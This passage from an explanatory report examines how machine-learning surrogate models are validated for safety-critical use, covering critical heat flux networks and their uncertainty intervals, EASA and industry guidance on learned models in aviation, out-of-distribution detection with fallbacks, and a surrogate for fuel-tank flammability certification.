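Traditional methods also struggled. The Bowring correlation's error rose from 27% to 74%. For the lookup table, it rose from about 20% to 36%, even with a correction for uneven heating. (Bourisaw and colleagues later corrected the data and have not repeated these calculations.)

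None of the network's five inputs describes how the heating varies along the tube. An unevenly heated tube can therefore have the same diameter, length, pressure, mass flux and quality as one in the training data, and a check based on distance from those data or on their convex hull would wrongly classify it as within the training range. The air-quality sensor had a similar problem in winter.

Of the collection's 651 uniform cases, 187 overlap or may overlap with the NRC database, so they may not be a blind test for a model trained on that database. Bourisaw and colleagues therefore provide the other 464 as a separate set.

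### Training a network to give its own interval

Using a single limit assumes that the error is about the same everywhere. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to vary the limit, using intervals intended to contain 95% of the measured values. Conformal prediction adds an interval to a finished model, while the other methods train a network to predict the critical heat flux and its uncertainty together.

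| Method | Coverage on test data | Average distance from prediction to each bound |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, constant width | 93.1% | 31.4% |
| Conformal prediction, varying width | 96.9% | 22.8% |
| Network that predicts its own variance | 97.2% | 20.8% |
| Network trained for coverage and narrow intervals | 96.0% | 19.2% below, 28.7% above |
| Bayesian network that predicts its own variance | 95.6% | 17.5% |

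The constant-width interval extended 302 kW/m² above and below each prediction. That is about 10% of a prediction of 3,000 kW/m² but 100% of a prediction of 302 kW/m², so the interval is a poor basis for a limit expressed as a ratio.

The fourth method is appealing because it can set the two bounds separately, and only the lower bound matters for safety. A lower bound 19.2% below the prediction corresponds to a limit of 1.24. If the values outside the bounds are split evenly between the two sides, only about 2.5% of all values fall below the lower bound, which is stricter than the usual criterion. But one version of this method was unreliable, giving an upper bound below its own prediction in 598 cases, or 2.6% of the data.

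All the methods gave wider intervals at outlet qualities between about 0.25 and 0.5, where one boiling mechanism replaces the other. With the varying conformal method, some bounds in this region were more than 100% away from the prediction. A lower bound more than 100% below the prediction would not allow the rod to produce any heat. A safety margin based on the average error could be too small in the transition region and larger than necessary elsewhere.

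The Bayesian network also estimated separate standard deviations for the uncertainty from the data (8.6%) and from the model (2.2%), which combine to 8.9%. If those estimates are right, removing the model's share would reduce the rough limit only from 1.17 to 1.16. However, the 2.2% does not include errors that all versions of the network share, and it is a poor guide to the model's uncertainty in conditions the data don't cover.

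Cazzola and colleagues split the data at random, so they measured coverage inside the training range. They first removed about 1,700 measurements with unreliable sources or conditions prone to unstable flow. The remaining data probably reflected the physics more clearly, but any limit based on the results would have to exclude those conditions too.

### Has a regulator accepted a smaller limit?

None of these studies reports that a regulator has accepted a learned correlation with a smaller limit. The NRC and the French nuclear safety authority, ASNR, each entered a model in the benchmark, but their participation in a research exercise does not amount to regulatory approval.

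The benchmark's first phase was not designed to provide all the evidence an application would need. Its data came from single tubes, whereas reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water flowing between neighbouring channels. A vendor would have to show how accurate the model was for its own fuel design across all the conditions in which the plant would rely on the limit.

The second phase of the benchmark covers uncertainty estimates, transfer to other channel shapes and ways to explain a model's predictions. The OECD NEA plans to start with unevenly heated tubes and with annular channels, where water flows around a heated rod inside a tube. The annular database has 2,215 measurements from 16 sources. Participants have until September 2027 to submit results for this step, and rod bundles come next.

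## What regulators ask of learned models

Learned models that run aboard an aircraft raise different problems for regulators than those engineers use on the ground to produce certification evidence. A cockpit network that predicts braking distance runs during the approach, and nobody can check its prediction before the crew relies on it. Engineers use a network that predicts reserve factors before the aircraft flies, so they can repeat the original stress analysis wherever they doubt the result. Most of the new aviation guidance on machine learning concerns models in operation.

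### Surrogates in the design office

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) gives the clearest statement on design-office tools, in a paragraph of a paper it prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The paragraph covers AI tools that approved organisations use, which would include aircraft manufacturers. A tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is dependable enough for its task) if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that check, EASA wants them to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

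On this principle, a surrogate that only suggests designs for an accepted simulation to check would probably need no qualification. But full verification can be difficult. Suppose a surrogate screens 10,000 load cases for a fuselage panel, and engineers repeat the stress analysis for the 50 with the lowest predicted reserve factors. They have still relied on the other 9,950 outputs to conclude that none of those cases was critical. If the surrogate overestimated the reserve factor in one of them, the panel could be too weak for a load case that nobody checked.

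EASA's paragraph describes an approach but isn't binding. The binding rules for this use are those that govern the analysis, such as the US requirement that manufacturers rely on structural analysis alone only where experience has shown the method to be reliable. These rules apply to neural networks in the same way as to any other method of calculating stress.

### Which texts are binding

EASA's most detailed guidance is its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA states in it that the document is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can refer to it in an individual certification project, for example through a Certification Review Item, which sets out how it will handle a particular matter. An applicant may therefore have to address the guidance before any of it becomes law. The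 paper has also had some influence outside the EU, where the UK CAA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to the first issue.

EASA proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that operate with no person present. These additions matter little for an ordinary surrogate, which engineers fit once to a fixed dataset.

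The formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulation on initial airworthiness among those EASA intends to amend. That regulation covers the approval of new designs, so later rules could affect surrogates used in design more directly.

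| Text | Status in autumn 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Yes |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed, responses awaited | No |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No, but EASA can invoke it in a project |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed June 2026 | No |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, the joint industry standard | Draft | No |
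| US rules on structures and fuel tanks | In force | Yes |

### The joint standard is still a draft

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on AI in aviation (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) since 2019. The committee began by comparing existing standards with the needs of learned systems. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes the review's purpose as finding out "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

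The standard meant to fill the gap has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a technical meeting of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as still in development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a later target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

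The committee hopes regulators will accept the standard as a means of compliance, a recognised way for applicants to satisfy the rules. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) explained that the standard's first issue would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Most surrogates fit that description. However, the standard's title refers to "systems and equipment implemented with machine learning", which suits a braking-distance network much better than a stress surrogate used only in the design office.

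### A declared domain and data to cover it

EASA's approach to a learned model in an aircraft system starts from an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the model must work as expected. The domain also guides the choice of training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) quotes EASA's requirement that the domain provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data".

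Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give altitude, lighting and weather as possible parameters. For instance, a system might be allowed to operate only between 10 am and 2 pm. For a panel surrogate, the parameters would be loads, thicknesses and materials. Separate limits on each parameter would miss new combinations, such as a heavy load on a thin skin.

The declared domain can also be larger than the training range, because engineers choose the domain according to where they need predictions, while the training range depends on the data they have. A surrogate can therefore extrapolate inside its declared domain, and an applicant cannot rule this out just by showing that every input stays within the domain. MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, looked at ways to assess whether data are complete and representative.

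The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of how to combine machine learning with safety engineering, explains why such evidence is always incomplete. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so engineers must assume that the right output between training points lies between the known outputs. This is reasonable for a stress that rises steadily with load, but not if a panel changes its buckling pattern between those points.

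The National Academies recommend that a separate team choose its own data for verification, and suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and checking whether the results agree. Using a separate team would improve the validation of many surrogates with little extra work, because engineers who choose both the training cases and the withheld regime can easily overlook the same condition in both.

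### From a bound to a fallback

EASA also wants to know how applicants verify that a model has adequate "generalisation and robustness properties". One way to express generalisation is as a limit on the failure rate for new inputs at a stated confidence, such as the limit on underestimates by the shifted braking-distance network. Such a limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, so engineers also need a way to recognise other inputs and handle them safely.

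A short calculation shows how these parts depend on one another. Let b be the bound on the failure rate inside the tested region, q the share of inputs in service that fall outside it, and d the share of those outside inputs that a detector catches. Assume that the fallback is safe and, to be cautious, that the surrogate fails on every outside input the detector misses. The overall failure rate p is then limited by

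p ≤ (1 − q)b + q(1 − d)

The table takes q as 1%.

| Share of outside inputs caught | Limit on p if b is 0.1% | Limit on p if b is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10% | 1.01% |
| 90% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.02% |

Without a detector, a tenfold improvement in the bound barely reduces the total risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from outside the tested region. A detector that catches 90% of inputs from outside that region reduces the risk far more. But q and d are usually guesses, while b comes from tests.

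A detector also raises false alarms. If it flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 90% of outside ones, about 6% of all cases go to the fallback. On the ground, the fallback is to run the original simulation, which limits the overall speed-up to about 17 times. In the cockpit there may be no time to run the simulation, and pilots could learn to ignore a system that gives a cautious default on 6% of landings.

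### What nobody can check before service

The National Academies distinguish two kinds of detector. An operational domain detector checks whether conditions are still within the declared domain, for example daylight and good weather. A novelty detector detects inputs unlike the model's training data, which can occur even within that domain.

Engineers build a domain detector by collecting examples of all the ways the system could leave the domain and training a classifier to recognise them. They set its threshold to catch essentially every departure without too many false alarms. Detecting new conditions is harder, because once engineers have an example of one, they usually want to train the model on it, and then it is no longer new. One solution is to hold some unusual cases back for testing and train the detector on more and more of the others. Engineers can then plot how its error on the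 held-back cases falls and extend the curve to estimate its error in service.

That estimate is itself an extrapolation, valid only if the unusual cases engineers thought of resemble the ones that will occur. The National Academies conclude that nobody can test this assumption before deployment. Their main worry is that a trained network learns to represent only the features its task required, so it may not detect that a new object differs from the training examples in some other way.

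Most of the study's examples come from computer vision, but surrogates can have a similar weakness. For example, a detector that used only the critical heat flux network's inputs could not have distinguished an unevenly heated tube from an evenly heated one. Someone has to notice the missing variable and measure it.

### Monitoring and what to do when it fails

According to Torens and Gupta, certification guidance requires engineers to monitor operating conditions and check whether they match the training data. EASA wants regulators to ask how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance in service. Its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, has described such monitoring for an AI-based traffic detection system, which he said might be certified early in 2026. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that a continuous safety assessment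 would support the system in service.

After engineers stop using a design surrogate, its prediction still determines the thickness of a panel or the date of an inspection. There may be no running model to monitor, but they can monitor whether the conditions they gave it still hold. If a surrogate had set the T-38's inspection intervals, a check on the software would have found nothing wrong when the Air Force changed how it flew the aircraft, but a record of flight loads might have revealed the problem.

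The fallback depends on how much time there is. In the National Academies' example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer until it can see better. An engineer with a doubtful prediction can similarly get more information by running the simulator or ordering a test, and keep the larger margin in the meantime. This is easier before the part is built. If a manufacturer has already made the panel thinner, the fallback may be to restrict how the aircraft flies.

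### A surrogate for fuel-tank certification

In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues describe a surrogate that could take over part of a civil certification analysis. The researchers, from Ghent University, the research institute imec and Boeing, studied a system that pumps nitrogen-enriched air into fuel tanks to reduce the risk of explosion. To certify such a system under US rules, engineers simulate more than 10,000 flights to estimate the fleet's exposure to flammable conditions.

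Heidari and colleagues used three-quarters of 12,000 simulated flights for training and the rest for testing. Their networks predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels throughout each flight. A minute counts as flammable if at least one temperature is in the dangerous range while at least one oxygen level is too high. They compared an earlier network that predicted 109 quantities with newer ones that predict only these 19.

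| Model | Flammable minutes it found | Minutes it called flammable that really were | Total flammable time, compared with the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network | 93.7% | 94.0% | 0.3% too low |
| Newer networks | 98.4% | 95.9% | 2.7% too high |
| Ensemble of newer networks | 98.6% | 97.5% | 1.1% too high |

The last column follows from the other two. The earlier network was the least accurate minute by minute but came closest to the correct total, because its missed minutes and false alarms almost cancelled out. An engineer who needs only a fleet average might accept this, but the errors may not cancel on a different mix of flights. The ensemble's overall accuracy of 99.97% means little, because the reported figures imply that only about 0.7% of minutes were flammable, so a model that never predicted a flammable minute would be about 99.3% accurate.

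They also tested whether an ensemble could detect unfamiliar conditions. Maintenance flights start with unusual oxygen levels, so they trained an ensemble without these flights and then measured its uncertainty on them. The estimated uncertainty was clearly higher than for ordinary flights, which is encouraging. But they don't report how accurate the predictions were on the withheld flights, so the test shows only that the ensemble could flag this regime. They also found that the ensembles were sometimes overconfident, and that coverage kept improving until they used around 23 networks.

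The data already included about as many simulated flights as a certification analysis needs, so the surrogate saves no computation the first time. It saves time when engineers repeat the analysis, perhaps after changing the nitrogen system, but the old training flights are least reliable in those cases. Heidari and colleagues call the work an initial step towards "eventual certification by analysis" and don't claim that a regulator has approved it. EASA's 2026 paper also doesn't mention any approved case of a learned model reducing a margin, though EASA didn't write it as a list of approvals.

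### Do learned models need additional evidence?

There is a good argument that learned surrogates don't need separate rules, at least when they are used on the ground. Existing rules already let manufacturers use analysis if they can show that it is reliable, and regulators have long accepted formulas fitted to data, such as critical heat flux correlations. In principle, a vendor could meet the same licensing requirements with a neural network. Simplicity alone does not make a formula safer, as Crater showed. If a regulator demanded more evidence for a well-tested network than for a poorly tested formula, manufacturers would have a reason to use the formula.

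EASA holds that learned models need additional evidence because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. The National Academies go further and conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training usually minimises the average error, so a model can perform well overall but badly in rare conditions. The Academies want engineers to set an accuracy target for each type of situation, collect enough data to meet it, and verify the model separately in each. They also call for better tools to specify training data, better tests for accidental patterns, and uncertainty estimates that match the errors in service.

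The National Academies' conclusion is probably too harsh for some surrogates. Their evidence on error rates comes mainly from cameras and other sensors in a changing environment, whereas a stress surrogate receives a list of exact numbers. Engineers can often check the surrogate by running the original simulation, and for small networks they can prove limits on the output. The concern about rare conditions still applies, because a surrogate with a low average error can make large errors on a few heavily loaded panels.

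If a rule accepts analysis when experience has shown the method to be reliable, the evidence it requires depends on what "method" means. A conventional stress program solves the same equations for every structure, so success on one wing is some evidence that it will work on the next. Two networks trained on the same data with the same procedure can still behave differently, as repeated training showed in the study of flat reactor channels. The relevant experience is therefore with one particular trained network, and it may not apply once engineers retrain it.

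The existing rules allow a surrogate but do not define what counts as validating one outside the range of its training data. EASA's guidance gives a more useful list of questions, but its 2026 paper sets no figures for how densely the data must cover the domain or how many inputs from outside the domain a detector may miss. For now, the applicant and the regulator would have to agree on those figures for each project.
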